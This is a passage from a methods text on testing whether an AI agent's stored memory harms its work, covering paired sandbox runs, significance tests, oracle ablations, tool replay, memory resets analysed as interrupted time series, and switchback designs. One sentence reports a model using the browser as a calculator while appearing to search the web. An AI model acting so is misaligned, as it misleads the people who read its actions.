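Lee and colleagues built this check into their study of WikiTrace, a memory system that links each stored lesson to the record of the task it came from. For each task $i$, let $B_i$ be the majority result of three runs without memory, where 1 is a success, and let $M_i$ be the result of a run with memory. They define

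$$\text{Gain} = P(M_i = 1 \mid B_i = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = P(M_i = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

Gain is the share of usually failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and Regression is the share of usually solved tasks that it fails with memory. Three further runs without memory, scored the same way, gave the Regression of 9.7% mentioned earlier.

With WikiTrace, Regression was 4.5%, compared with 9.7% when the same agent tried the tasks again, so the agent with memory failed less often. Without that comparison, 4.5% could suggest that the memory broke one solved task in 22. Gain needs the same correction, because an agent sometimes solves a task on a fresh attempt that it usually fails. WikiTrace's Gain was 35 points above the rerun rate, while the existing memory methods were 7 to 14 points above it.

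Choosing tasks that the agent seems to have mastered does not remove chance either. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task will complete it three times in a row 73% of the time, and still has a 10% chance of failing the next run. This applies to the 355 failures with memory described earlier. For each one, the language model judge in Lee and colleagues' study found the first step at which the failed run departed from a successful one and looked for a cause:

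| Cause according to the judge | Failures |
|---|---|
| The stored item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was sound but did not apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misread or misused a sound item | 45 |
| The agent followed one item when a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to any stored item | 171 |

Some of the 171 failures in the last row were not due to chance. The judge could attribute a failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item or its actions followed one, so harm from a longer prompt would also count as "no link". The agent's stated reasoning also may not reveal what produced the failure. Still, an operator who attributed every such failure to memory would have had no identifiable item to repair in nearly half of the cases.

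### How many pairs to run

Only the pairs that disagree show which memory did better. Let $p_b$ be the share of requests that succeed only with the reference memory, and $p_f$ the share that succeed only with the current one. Write $p = p_b + p_f$ for the total disagreement and $d = p_b - p_f$ for the net loss. The documentation of Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a tool for planning such studies, gives a formula that works out here as

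$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p - d^2}}{d}\right)^2$$

for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If 20% of pairs disagree and the net loss is 5 points, then

$$n = \left(\frac{0.877 + 0.374}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 625$$

A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic, since chance alone produced 18% in the example above. Detecting a drop in success from 85% to 80% by comparing two separate samples would take about 900 requests in each.

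Suppose the operator runs 625 pairs, and 78 succeed only with the launch memory while 47 succeed only with the current one. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, compares those two counts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(78 - 47)^2}{78 + 47} \approx 7.7$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. For small samples, the choice of which version of the test to use matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version detects real differences considerably less often than the version above or the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the earlier example of eight newly failed probes and two recoveries, the exact p-value was 11%, and the mid-p value is 6.5%.

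The interaction is harder to estimate than the effect of memory in either row of the crossing, because it is the difference between those two effects. With 625 pairs in each row and 20% disagreement in both, the estimate of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 1 to 11. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs.

Running each request several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from reruns. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this noise from the noise of sampling a limited set of questions, and finds that rerun noise is usually larger when models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when compared separately and by 8 when paired. Pairing and averaging together reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

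Repeating requests takes more runs than adding new ones, however. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in the example comes from reruns. If each request were run five times with the memory and five times without it, about 250 requests would be enough instead of 625, but total runs would double from 1,250 to 2,500. An operator with plenty of traffic should therefore add requests, while one whose agent gets only 250 suitable requests a month can add repeats.

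Fixing the random seed is a poor substitute. Wang calls it brittle because it works only with exactly the same model. Different memories also produce different prompts, so the same seed would not make the two runs follow the same path.

### Finding the stage that failed

Once paired runs have shown that memory does harm, the operator needs to know whether to repair what the agent stores, how it searches, or how it uses what it finds. Zhu and colleagues locate the fault by replacing one stage at a time with an "oracle", a stand-in that performs the stage perfectly. Suppose the operator does this for the new requests in the crossing:

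| Condition | What the agent reads | Success |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | Whatever its own search returns from its own memory | 68% |
| Oracle retrieval | Every relevant item in its own memory | 74% |
| Oracle context | The original passages that state the relevant facts | 83% |

Better search would recover 6 points, since the agent had stored what it needed but did not find it. Better writing to memory would recover another 9 points, because the memory had lost or garbled facts from the original conversations. The remaining 17% of requests fail even when the model is given the right passages. In a live sample, these include requests that are too hard for the agent whatever its memory contains.

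The oracles also return competing facts, such as someone else's bank or an old address, without marking the correct one, because choosing it is part of the model's task.

This test compares the agent with a version that has a perfect memory, while the crossing uses a version with the launch memory. Restoring the launch memory would raise success by 12 points to 80%, and repairing both search and writing would raise it by 15 points to 83%. Restoring the memory is quicker, but the same faults would build up again.

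The same wrong answer can require different repairs in different systems. In the earlier budget app case, six memory systems named StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank. Oracle retrieval corrected three of them. The other three needed the original passages because their memories no longer contained the right connection. One of these, Mem0, had stored the app's name and ZephyrBank's name but nothing linking them.

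A good score with oracle context can still overstate performance, because the model reads clean passages with little else around them. Zhu and colleagues also placed the same passages among the material each system had given the model. With GPT-6 Luna at session 50, errors rose from 2% to 20% for Mem0 and from 3% to 14% for the Consolidating system, but stayed at 2% for Naive RAG, which returns raw conversation. An operator who sees such a rise should check what else the memory puts into the prompt.

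Some systems place the whole memory in the prompt, so they have no search step to replace. For these systems, the operator can check whether the fact is in the memory text. If it is missing, the agent failed to store it; otherwise, the model overlooked it. Zhu and colleagues treat all these results as signs of which stage probably failed, not as an exact division of causes.

AgingBench's generator planted the facts, so it can supply the right passages automatically. For live requests, a person has to find the passages in the history, and should do this for a random sample of requests. If 10% of results change between two conditions, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 215 requests. The method suits facts better than general lessons, which may have no single correct passage. If the operator suspects a lesson, they can delete it from a copy of the memory and rerun the affected requests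 several times.

### Old requests whose answers are already in memory

The current memory may contain the agent's records of the launch requests and their answers. The agent can then look up an answer instead of working it out, which makes the memory seem better on launch requests than it is. Suppose 4 of the 84 points scored on launch requests with the current memory come from such answers. Without them, memory would lower the score on those requests by 10 points, and the interaction would shrink from 6 points to 2.

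Pu and colleagues label each stored record with the task it came from, so their system can exclude records of the task it is working on. An operator can do the same if the memory keeps separate records, but not if it merges hundreds of tasks into one summary. The safer method is to set aside a random share of requests at launch, have people or a separate copy of the agent answer them, and keep them out of the main agent's memory. An operator who did not do this can still trust the row for new requests, where each run uses the memory from just before the request arrived.

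### Tools and actions in a replay

If a request to refund an order is run a second time, a working agent will refuse to pay again because the database already lists the order as refunded. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live replay, which queries the real systems and gets different results because the world has changed, from a replay that returns the recorded answers.

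Recorded answers work only if the sandbox can match them to the right calls. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes an insurance-style case in which an agent looks up a policy before a submission instead of after it. If the sandbox returns the answers in their original order, the agent gets the wrong document and fails needlessly. Matching each call by its arguments and the current session state prevents this.

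Matching does not help when the agent makes a call that nobody recorded, and this can bias the comparison between memories. Because the recordings come from live runs with the current memory, a rerun with that memory will tend to repeat the same calls, while a run with the launch memory may make different calls that have no recorded answer. If the sandbox then returns an error, it makes the launch memory look worse and hides real damage from the current memory. The operator should count missing answers separately for each memory.

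A language model can fill the gaps by simulating the tool. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But a simulated answer can look realistic and still be false, such as a wrong account balance for a particular customer, so the operator should use recorded data wherever it exists.

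Some actions, such as sending an email or charging a card, must never take effect during a test. The sandbox can save the attempted action for scoring and return an ordinary confirmation. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a language model to simulate 281 tools, because testing with live ones could alter real customer data and run into rate limits. The simulator in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) also answers each tool call itself, and keeps its answers consistent with the conversation and earlier calls.

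The customer's recorded replies cannot be reused either, because they may no longer make sense once the agent says something new. Williams and colleagues regenerate only the next response, and in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. In a memory test, the agent's earlier replies may also repeat facts from the current memory, which would make those facts available to the run with the launch memory. Starting from each customer's first message avoids this, but it misses failures that arise only later in the conversation.

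Before trusting any difference, the operator should check that the sandbox reproduces live results when nothing has changed. In the example, new requests with the current memory should succeed about 68% of the time in both the sandbox and the live service. Williams and colleagues ran this kind of check by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Their worst forecast was for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the sandbox and the real service. With a perfect sandbox, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from an older model.

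### Privacy

Replay copies customers' messages and the agent's notes about them into a test system. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, removed identifying details automatically, and reported only totals. They also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their estimates therefore best describe the remaining traffic. If an operator applies similar filters, its results may not hold for the customers it excludes.

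Removing names can also distort a memory test. If the request says "[customer]" and the memory says "Michael Thompson", the agent cannot connect them, so useful notes appear worthless. The operator should replace each name with its own invented name and use that name throughout the request, the memory and the tool records. If a customer later asks the company to delete their data, the operator must also remove it from the saved snapshots. The operator should also drop that customer's requests from all four cells of the crossing so that the cells still cover comparable cases.

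## Resetting the memory and reading the break in the series

Paired runs take place in a sandbox, where customers never see the answers. An operator can also reset the live agent's accumulated state to a reference state while the agent stays in service, then look for a break in its failure rate. Health researchers call this kind of study an interrupted time series. They measure an outcome at regular intervals before and after a change on a known date, and use the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the change.

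Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002), in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*, explain the method with a case from the US. In September 1981 New Hampshire's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Among 860 patients who took several drugs, the average fell at once from about five prescriptions a month to fewer than three. Eleven months later the state replaced the cap with a one-dollar charge, and the average rose to about 4.7.

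Segmented regression fits one straight line before the change and another after it:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) X_t + \varepsilon_t$$

For an agent, $Y_t$ is the failure rate on day $t$, $t_0$ is the day of the reset, and $X_t$ is 0 before the reset and 1 from then on. The starting level is $\beta_0$ and the slope before the reset is $\beta_1$. The level term $\beta_2$ is the jump at the reset, the slope term $\beta_3$ is the change in slope, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error.

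The last term is easy to get wrong. A widely used tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), originally multiplied $X_t$ by $t$ instead of $t - t_0$, which makes $\beta_2$ the gap between the two lines at day 0. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected the formula in a corrigendum. Suppose failures rise from 8% to 28% in 40 days, drop to 16% at a reset, and then rise by 0.3 points a day. The corrected formula gives a jump of −12 points. The original gives −4, because the second line, extended back to day 0, reaches 4%, while the first line starts at 8%.

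The choice can also change the result of a significance test. In *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025) fitted both versions to data on heart attacks in Sicily before and after a smoking ban, and got a p-value of 0.002 for the drop at the ban and 0.18 for the gap at time zero.

### Twelve points gone and eight left

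Suppose an agent's failure rate rises steadily from 8% to 28% over 40 days. The operator erases its memory, and the rate drops to 16%, then rises by 0.5 percentage points a day, as before. The regression gives $\beta_0 = 8$, $\beta_1 = 0.5$, $\beta_2 = -12$ and $\beta_3 = 0$. With 200 requests a day, 40 days on each side and independent errors, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 9.5 to 14.5 points.

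Erasing the stored state lowered the agent's failure rate by 12 percentage points, but the rate is still 8 points higher than at launch. The remaining increase may come from harder requests, a changed model, changed tools, a stricter scorer, or accumulated state that the reset missed, such as files the agent wrote.

The reset provides a comparison that ordinary logs lack, because it changes the agent's age but not its start date. A single reset measures only the total after 40 days. If the harm grew at a constant rate, memory added 0.3 points a day and everything else added 0.2, but the puzzle experiments give little reason to expect constant growth.

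It is tempting to read the renewed rise as proof that memory is doing harm again. But the slope after the reset is still the sum of an age slope and a period slope, and many pairs of slopes add up to 0.5. A second reset on day 80, when failures have reached 36%, would distinguish them:

| Daily rise from new memory | Daily rise from other causes | Failures after a second reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0 | 16% |
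| 0.3 points | 0.2 points | 24% |
| 0 | 0.5 points | 36% |

A slope that flattens after the reset is just as ambiguous, because the new notes may be harmless or the requests may have stopped getting harder.

### A reset also erases useful lessons

The 12-point drop is a net effect. Suppose the agent learned useful lessons in a pilot before day 0 that lower its failure rate by 4 points, and its later notes raise the rate by 16 points. Erasing the whole memory would then take the failure rate from 28% to 28 − 16 + 4 = 16%. That is still 8 points above the launch level, and 4 of those points would come from the reset itself, because it erased lessons the agent had at launch.

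The agent may learn those lessons again. If this takes ten days, the failure rate rises only from 16% to 17% in that time, because the relearned lessons offset most of the daily rise. After that, it climbs by 0.5 points a day. A single straight line fitted to all 40 days after the reset would start at 13.9% and suggest a drop of about 14 points. Users experienced a drop of 12 points on the day of the reset, and the later notes had caused 16 points of harm, so the estimate from the line matches neither.

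Wagner and colleagues recommend leaving such a transition out of the regression or, with enough data, giving it its own segment. If the operator leaves out the first ten days here and extends the later line back to day 40, the estimated drop is 16 points. The operator should report both this figure and the drop on the first day, because users experience the transition even if the regression leaves it out.

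The operator should choose the length of the transition before the reset. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the form of the effect from the outcome data makes chance fluctuations more likely to look like an effect. Trying several lengths afterwards is still a useful check if the operator reports them all. *Long-term trends in surgical site infection after elective groin hernia repair* evaluates a set of measures against infection and compares results with zero to three calendar quarters left out as the transition. The estimated drop in the infection rate stayed between 0.26 and 0.35 percentage points and was never statistically significant.

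### Other explanations for a break

Slow changes, such as a gradual rise in difficulty, are part of the trend both before and after the reset, so they cannot easily produce a sudden drop. The main dangers are other changes that happen at about the same time as the reset, and errors in judging what is unusual.

| Threat | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation: neighbouring days resemble each other | The rate stays above or below the fitted line for days at a time | Use an estimator that allows for it |
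| Seasonality | A similar drop occurs at the same point in earlier weeks or months | Model the cycle, and reset in the middle of it |
| Another change on the same day | The version records show a change, or empty-memory runs improve too | Keep other changes away from the reset, and compare with a control |
| A reset in response to a bad week | The last week lies well above the earlier trend | Fix the date in advance or draw it by lot |
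| Leftovers in files, mailboxes or user habits | The reset agent fails more often than a new one on the same requests | Clear every store, and compare with a new agent in a clean environment |

Autocorrelation leaves the estimated drop unbiased but makes it look more certain than it is. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous day's, the interval in the example should be about 1.5 times as wide. The usual check, the Durbin-Watson test, often fails to detect autocorrelation. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated 48-point series with an autocorrelation of 0.2, and the test detected it in only 7%.

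Turner, Forbes and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares for series with fewer than 12 points. For longer series they prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which underestimates the autocorrelation less than the other methods. In *In praise of Prais-Winsten*, Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023) favour the Prais-Winsten method, which estimates the correlation between successive errors and transforms the data to remove it. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary least squares. Its coverage was only 88% for series of 50 points or fewer, so its intervals were still too narrow.

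The choice of statistical method can change the conclusion. Bottomley and colleagues reanalysed data on the introduction of a pneumonia vaccine in Kenya, and every method gave an estimated reduction in severe cases of 26% to 28%. The confidence interval was 12% to 40% with ordinary least squares, but −2% to 47% with Prais-Winsten, which includes zero. They also cite *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021), in which two methods gave conflicting results on statistical significance in 4% to 25% of comparisons, depending on the pair.

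More data helps, provided it covers both sides of the break. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) found that an effect must be larger to be detected when the series is short, when autocorrelation is high, or when the break comes earlier or later than halfway. Wagner and colleagues mention a common recommendation of at least 12 points on each side and 100 observations per point. The 12 points are meant to cover a full year of monthly data and don't come from a power calculation. Forty days of an agent's daily figures cover several weekly cycles but barely one monthly cycle. If month-end invoices raise the failure rate by 5 percentage points, a reset on the first of the month would appear to have caused the drop when they stop.

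Resets often coincide with other changes because operators install a new version when they restart the agent. To control for such changes, Wagner and colleagues describe tracking a related outcome that the intervention should not affect. In a study of drugs that Medicaid stopped covering, the researchers also followed prescriptions for insulin, digoxin and eye ointments, which stayed stable. For an agent, daily empty-memory runs on fixed probes serve as this control, since a reset cannot change their results.

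The set of customers can also change. In the hernia study, the estimated drop shrank from 0.35 to 0.08 percentage points when the researchers kept only the six hospitals with data from both periods. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but a similar check is worth running on the agent, limited to customers who used it both before and after the reset.

The most misleading breaks occur because operators rarely reset an agent that is doing well. Suppose an agent's weekly failure rate varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and its memory has no effect on that rate. The operator resets it after any week above 26%. Those weeks average about 27.8% and the weeks that follow average 20%, so each reset seems to cut the failure rate by almost 8 points, but this is regression to the mean. Leaving the bad week out when fitting the regression model removes most of the error if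 weeks are independent, but less if bad weeks come in runs.

Users can also react before the reset. Patients filled 6.2 prescriptions on average in the month before New Hampshire's cap, apparently to stock up, and Wagner and colleagues excluded that month. Customers who hear that an agent is about to lose its memory may rush to finish complicated business with it, which would make the days before the reset look worse than usual.

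State that survives a reset usually hides part of the effect of accumulation. Suppose an agent has copied a wrong price into a spreadsheet, and the operator clears the agent's notes but not the spreadsheet. The agent will keep quoting the wrong price, and those failures will be counted in the 8 points that remain. Users' habits can instead make the reset itself cause failures. A customer who has learned to write "the usual order, please" will get a worse answer after the reset, even though nothing was wrong with the memory.

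### Agents that keep their memory

Agents that are not reset show what would have happened without the reset better than an extended trend line does. Suppose an operator has ten agents with failure rates around 28% and resets five of them, chosen at random. The failure rate falls to 16% in the reset agents. It also falls to 25% in the others, because a provider repaired a tool on the same day. The reset therefore accounts for 9 points of the 12-point drop in the reset agents.

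*Implementing Germ Defence digital behaviour change intervention via all primary care practices* used such a comparison in England during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rates of illness rose and fell with waves of infection and the seasons, but similarly in practices with and without the intervention. There was no clear sign of an effect on any of eight health outcomes.

The operator can also reset each agent on a different day, which separates the effect of the resets from the effect of anything that reaches all the agents on one date, such as a model update. Unlike in the fleet with staggered starts, each agent can also be compared with itself before and after its reset.

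Choosing the reset dates at random also gives a test that needs no assumptions about autocorrelation or trends. Suppose the operator picks an agent's reset day at random from 40 candidates. If the reset does nothing, there is a 1 in 40 chance that the largest one-day fall among those 40 days happens on the chosen day. With three agents and independent draws, the chance that this happens for all three is 1 in 64,000.

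### Alternating between two memories

A switchback experiment produces many breaks in a single agent's series by turning a treatment on and off for the whole system. Researchers used the idea in the 1930s to compare diets for dairy cows, and ride-hailing companies now use it to test prices across a city. An agent's operator can save two memories, the accumulated one and a reference, and toss a coin at the start of each block of days to decide which to load.

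The number of blocks matters more than the number of requests. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which provide only 20 independent treatment assignments. With five blocks there are 32 possible sequences of coin tosses, so even the most extreme result has a one-sided p-value of about 3%.

The main difficulty is carryover, the effect that one block has on outcomes in the next. A customer who gets a wrong answer on Friday may complain on Monday, when the agent is running with the other memory. Suppose the accumulated memory raises the failure rate by 12 points, the memories alternate strictly in five-day blocks, and on the first two days of each block, half of the memory effect comes from the previous block's memory. The failure rate on those two days is then the same for both memories, and the average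 difference over all five days is 7.2 points instead of 12.

The usual remedy is to discard the start of each block. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that a treatment stops affecting outcomes after a fixed number of periods, $m$, which the experimenter has to choose. To check this choice, Liu and Zhong test whether effects last longer than one period, then longer than two, and so on, and stop at the first test that does not reject. This gives a lower bound on how long carryover lasts, so a nonrejection does not prove that it has ended.

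In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) allow carryover to fade gradually without ever reaching zero. In their model, running a standard switchback 64 times as long reduces its error only to a quarter, whereas without carryover the error would fall to an eighth. Discarding a suitable number of periods after each switch recovers nearly all of this loss.

Hu and Wager's result assumes that the system gradually forgets its past. They state that this excludes systems in which the effects of early actions accumulate or persist. An agent with memory is such a system. If it carries its notes from one block to the next, no waiting period will remove the influence of the earlier blocks.

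The operator can prevent carryover through memory by reloading a saved copy of the agent's memory at the start of every block. Carryover through customers, files and unfinished tasks remains, but it is more likely to fade. The saved copy also becomes outdated as the experiment goes on. The operator can refresh it with the records of all recent blocks, including those run with the reference memory, but should do so on a fixed schedule. Whether or not the copy is refreshed, the experiment measures the effect of that saved memory and not how the effect grows.

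With several agents, the operator can load the accumulated memory into half of them each day and the reference memory into the rest, so a bad day affects both groups equally. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) combines this kind of balance, which increases statistical power, with protection against carryover. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists cases where switchbacks may be unsuitable, including large carryover, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems. An agent in the middle of week-long projects has the first two problems.

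### Clearing one store at a time

Many agents keep several stores, such as notes about customers, general lessons and files. Clearing them separately shows which of them does the harm. In the example with the pilot lessons, the results would be:

| Cleared | Failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| Customer notes only | 12% |
| Lessons only | 32% |
| Both | 16% |

The full reset lowers the failure rate by 12 points, but clearing only the customer notes would lower it by 16. An operator who tried only the full reset would lose the lessons and miss the larger reduction.

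Clearing one store at a time can miss a mistake that two stores share. If a wrong delivery address is in both the notes and a file, clearing only one won't change the agent's behavior, so the test has to clear both to reveal the harm. Three stores have eight combinations, and testing them all is feasible with saved copies or a fleet but slow with one live agent.

Engineers have used partial resets in the same way on conventional software. In *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors*, Cotroneo, Iannillo and colleagues (2020) ran phones from four manufacturers under a constant workload for hours and found that they gradually became less responsive. Measurements pointed to a central operating system process. The researchers then cleaned up selected data structures without restarting the whole phone, and confirmed that these structures contributed significantly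 to the slowdown.

### Separating overload from ageing

Engineers call a restart that clears accumulated faults software rejuvenation. A slow server may need one, or it may simply have too much to do. De Melo (2017), in *SWARE*, proposes an experiment in three phases to tell these apart:

1. **Stress:** put the system under a heavy workload until its performance declines.
2. **Wait:** stop the workload and observe the system for about as long again. If it recovers by itself, it was only overloaded. If it stays degraded, it has aged.
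3. **Rejuvenate:** restart or replace the software and see whether performance returns.

De Melo tried this over 13 days on a small cloud system, repeatedly attaching and detaching virtual disks to stress it. Throughout, a web server on the system received 2,000 requests a second, a rate it had handled easily beforehand. Its response times and errors rose during the stress and stayed high after the disk operations stopped. They returned to normal when the virtual machine was moved to a fresh host. The move also changed the physical machine, so the recovery does not completely isolate the software as the cause.

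Yazvinskyi, Bogatinovski and colleagues (2024), in *On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack*, dropped the waiting phase because an idle system has no response time to measure. They ran a cloud platform under load for 24 hours, redeployed it, and then ran the same kind of load for another hour. They note that redeployment clears the ageing within the platform but only part of the ageing in the operating system and other software beneath it. Resetting an agent's memory has the same problem when it leaves files behind.

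An idle agent produces no failures, so its operator can replace the waiting phase with a week of requests like those at launch and send the harder ones to staff. Suppose the agent failed on 8% of such requests at launch. If it fails on 8% again, the harder requests explain the earlier decline. If it fails on 20% and a reset brings this down to 8%, the erased state was responsible. If it still fails on 20% after the reset, the operator should check the model, tools, scorer and any state the reset missed. The operator should make the agent's memory read-only during the week, because notes from the easy requests might otherwise replace or dilute the ones that caused the failures.

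### What a reset costs the users

A deliberate reset can harm the people who rely on the agent. The agent may forget a promised refund or a customer's allergy, and if the memory was useful overall, service will be worse for as long as the experiment runs. The operator should first save a snapshot, move open commitments and safety information to a store that the reset does not touch, and decide what failure rate would trigger restoring the old memory. Any information the agent keeps through the reset becomes part of the reference state, so the measured effect does not include its influence.

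Regular resets can still be worthwhile if memory does steady harm. Andrzejak and Silva (2007) choose rejuvenation schedules that maximise a server's average performance, with the option of a minimum level below which it must never fall. For an agent, suppose memory adds $h$ points of failures a day and each reset costs $R$ points in total while the agent relearns. With a reset every $n$ days, the average loss is about

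$$\frac{hn}{2} + \frac{R}{n}$$

which is smallest at $n = \sqrt{2R/h}$. If $h = 0.3$ and each reset adds 12 points of failures a day for five days, then $R = 60$ and the best interval is 20 days. The average loss is then 6 points, compared with 7.5 for a reset every 40 days.

The operator can usually test whether memory does harm by resetting a copy of the agent instead of the live one. The copy starts with the reference memory and receives the same requests as the live agent, but its answers go only to the scorer. If the copy keeps writing to its own memory for several weeks, the operator can also see how long relearning takes. Running the copy roughly doubles the computation and requires the same simulated tools as a paired run. It also can't capture effects that depend on customers seeing the answers, such as a complaint after a forgotten promise. Once the copy has shown that the risk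 to users is small, the operator can measure those effects by resetting a few randomly chosen live agents.

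## When an agent's history changes what it is asked to do

A reset copy of an agent receives the same requests as the live one, so it cannot show what customers would have asked an agent with no memory of them. Someone whose agent knows their suppliers and past orders may ask it to renegotiate a contract, but might trust an agent without that memory only with stock queries. In that case the accumulated memory has caused some of the input drift, and if the harder requests lead to a decline in performance, the memory is also a cause of that decline.

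One reason requests change is trust. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), automation researchers have long held that people rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. A memory that makes an agent seem reliable should therefore bring it more work, though not necessarily harder work. The kind of work can change too. In a trial of 57 experienced software developers by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, some said that with AI agents they attempted different types of task, ones that suited the agents' strengths.

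Customers who notice an agent's mistakes may also stop asking it for the things it gets wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback after each conversation adjusted how much they relied on an assistant according to its record. In a second experiment, without feedback, participants' confidence moved towards the assistant's position by 43 to 46 percentage points on average, whatever its record. If customers can see that an agent's refunds fail, they may therefore stop requesting them, which can raise the agent's success rate even though it hasn't improved. But they may keep asking about a price that the agent fluently misquotes from outdated information, because they may not notice the error.

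An agent's past work can also return as part of a request. For example, an agent following an outdated note in its memory might put a wrong price in a spreadsheet, which a customer later attaches to a new request. Both halves of a paired run then receive the wrong price, so the memory seems harmless even though it caused the error. To avoid this, the operator can treat attachments that the agent wrote as accumulated state and correct them in the reference run.

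### Direct and total effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes the total effect of a cause, which includes the effects of everything that changes in response to it, from its direct effect, which is the effect when the intermediate variables are held fixed. Here the cause is the agent's memory, and the intermediate variable is the requests it receives. The accumulation effect is a direct effect because it compares two memories on the same requests.

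Suppose an operator draws lots to decide which agents keep their memory and which lose it every week. After some months the results are:

| | Agents that keep memory | Agents that lose memory |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 95% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 75% | 75% |
| Share of hard tasks | 40% | 20% |
| Overall success | 87% | 91% |

The agents with memory are no worse at either kind of task, so the direct effect is zero. But customers bring them twice as many hard tasks, so the total effect on the success rate is −4 points.

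The total can be negative even when memory helps. Let $S(m, r)$ be the success rate with memory $m$ on requests $r$, where 1 stands for the agents that keep their memory and 0 for those that lose it. Then

$$S(1, r_1) - S(0, r_0) = \underbrace{S(1, r_0) - S(0, r_0)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{S(1, r_1) - S(1, r_0)}_{\text{effect through requests}}$$

If memory raised success on hard tasks from 75% to 80%, the direct effect would be +1 point, because only 20% of the requests in $r_0$ are hard. The effect through requests would be −3 points. Overall success would still be lower with memory (89%) than without it (91%).

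In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a new model from the effect of people changing their prompts in response. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, and randomly gave them either DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing their prompts to suit the newer model.

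The users' response raised performance in that experiment but lowers the average in the example above. Jahani and colleagues gave each participant a fixed picture to copy, so participants could change only how they asked for it. An agent's customers can also change what they ask for.

### Which effect a decision needs

Pearl illustrates the choice with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. We need the drug's total effect to decide whether it benefits patients who use aspirin as they do now. Deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment requires the drug's direct effect both with aspirin and without it.

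For an agent, the operator's decisions divide in a similar way:

| Decision | Effect needed |
|---|---|
| Whether to correct or delete notes while the requests stay as they are | Direct effect on current requests |
| Whether to use memory in a service where staff assign the tasks | Direct effect on the mix they will assign |
| Whether to offer memory to customers who choose their own tasks | Total effect |

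If the operator reweights both groups to the same task mix, as before, the 4-point difference disappears. This adjustment is correct for estimating memory's direct effect, but it removes the total effect, because memory caused the change in task mix.

The adjusted estimate of the direct effect can also be wrong, even in a randomised trial, because tasks with the same label can differ in difficulty. Randomisation makes the customers comparable at the start, but it doesn't ensure that their later requests are comparable. If customers whose agents keep their memory describe hard tasks more vaguely than other customers do, memory will seem harmful.

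Paired runs avoid this problem. Pearl notes that measuring a drug's direct effect at each patient's usual aspirin intake would require testing the same patients with and without the drug, which is rarely feasible. But an operator can run the same request twice in a sandbox, once with the agent's accumulated history and once without it.

Memory can be worth keeping even when agents that have it succeed less often. For every 100 requests in the example, agents with memory complete 57 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, while those without it complete 76 easy and 15 hard. If failures do no harm, memory is worth keeping once a hard task is worth more than about 1.27 easy ones. That threshold may change if a failed hard task does serious damage.

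### Users who have been around longer

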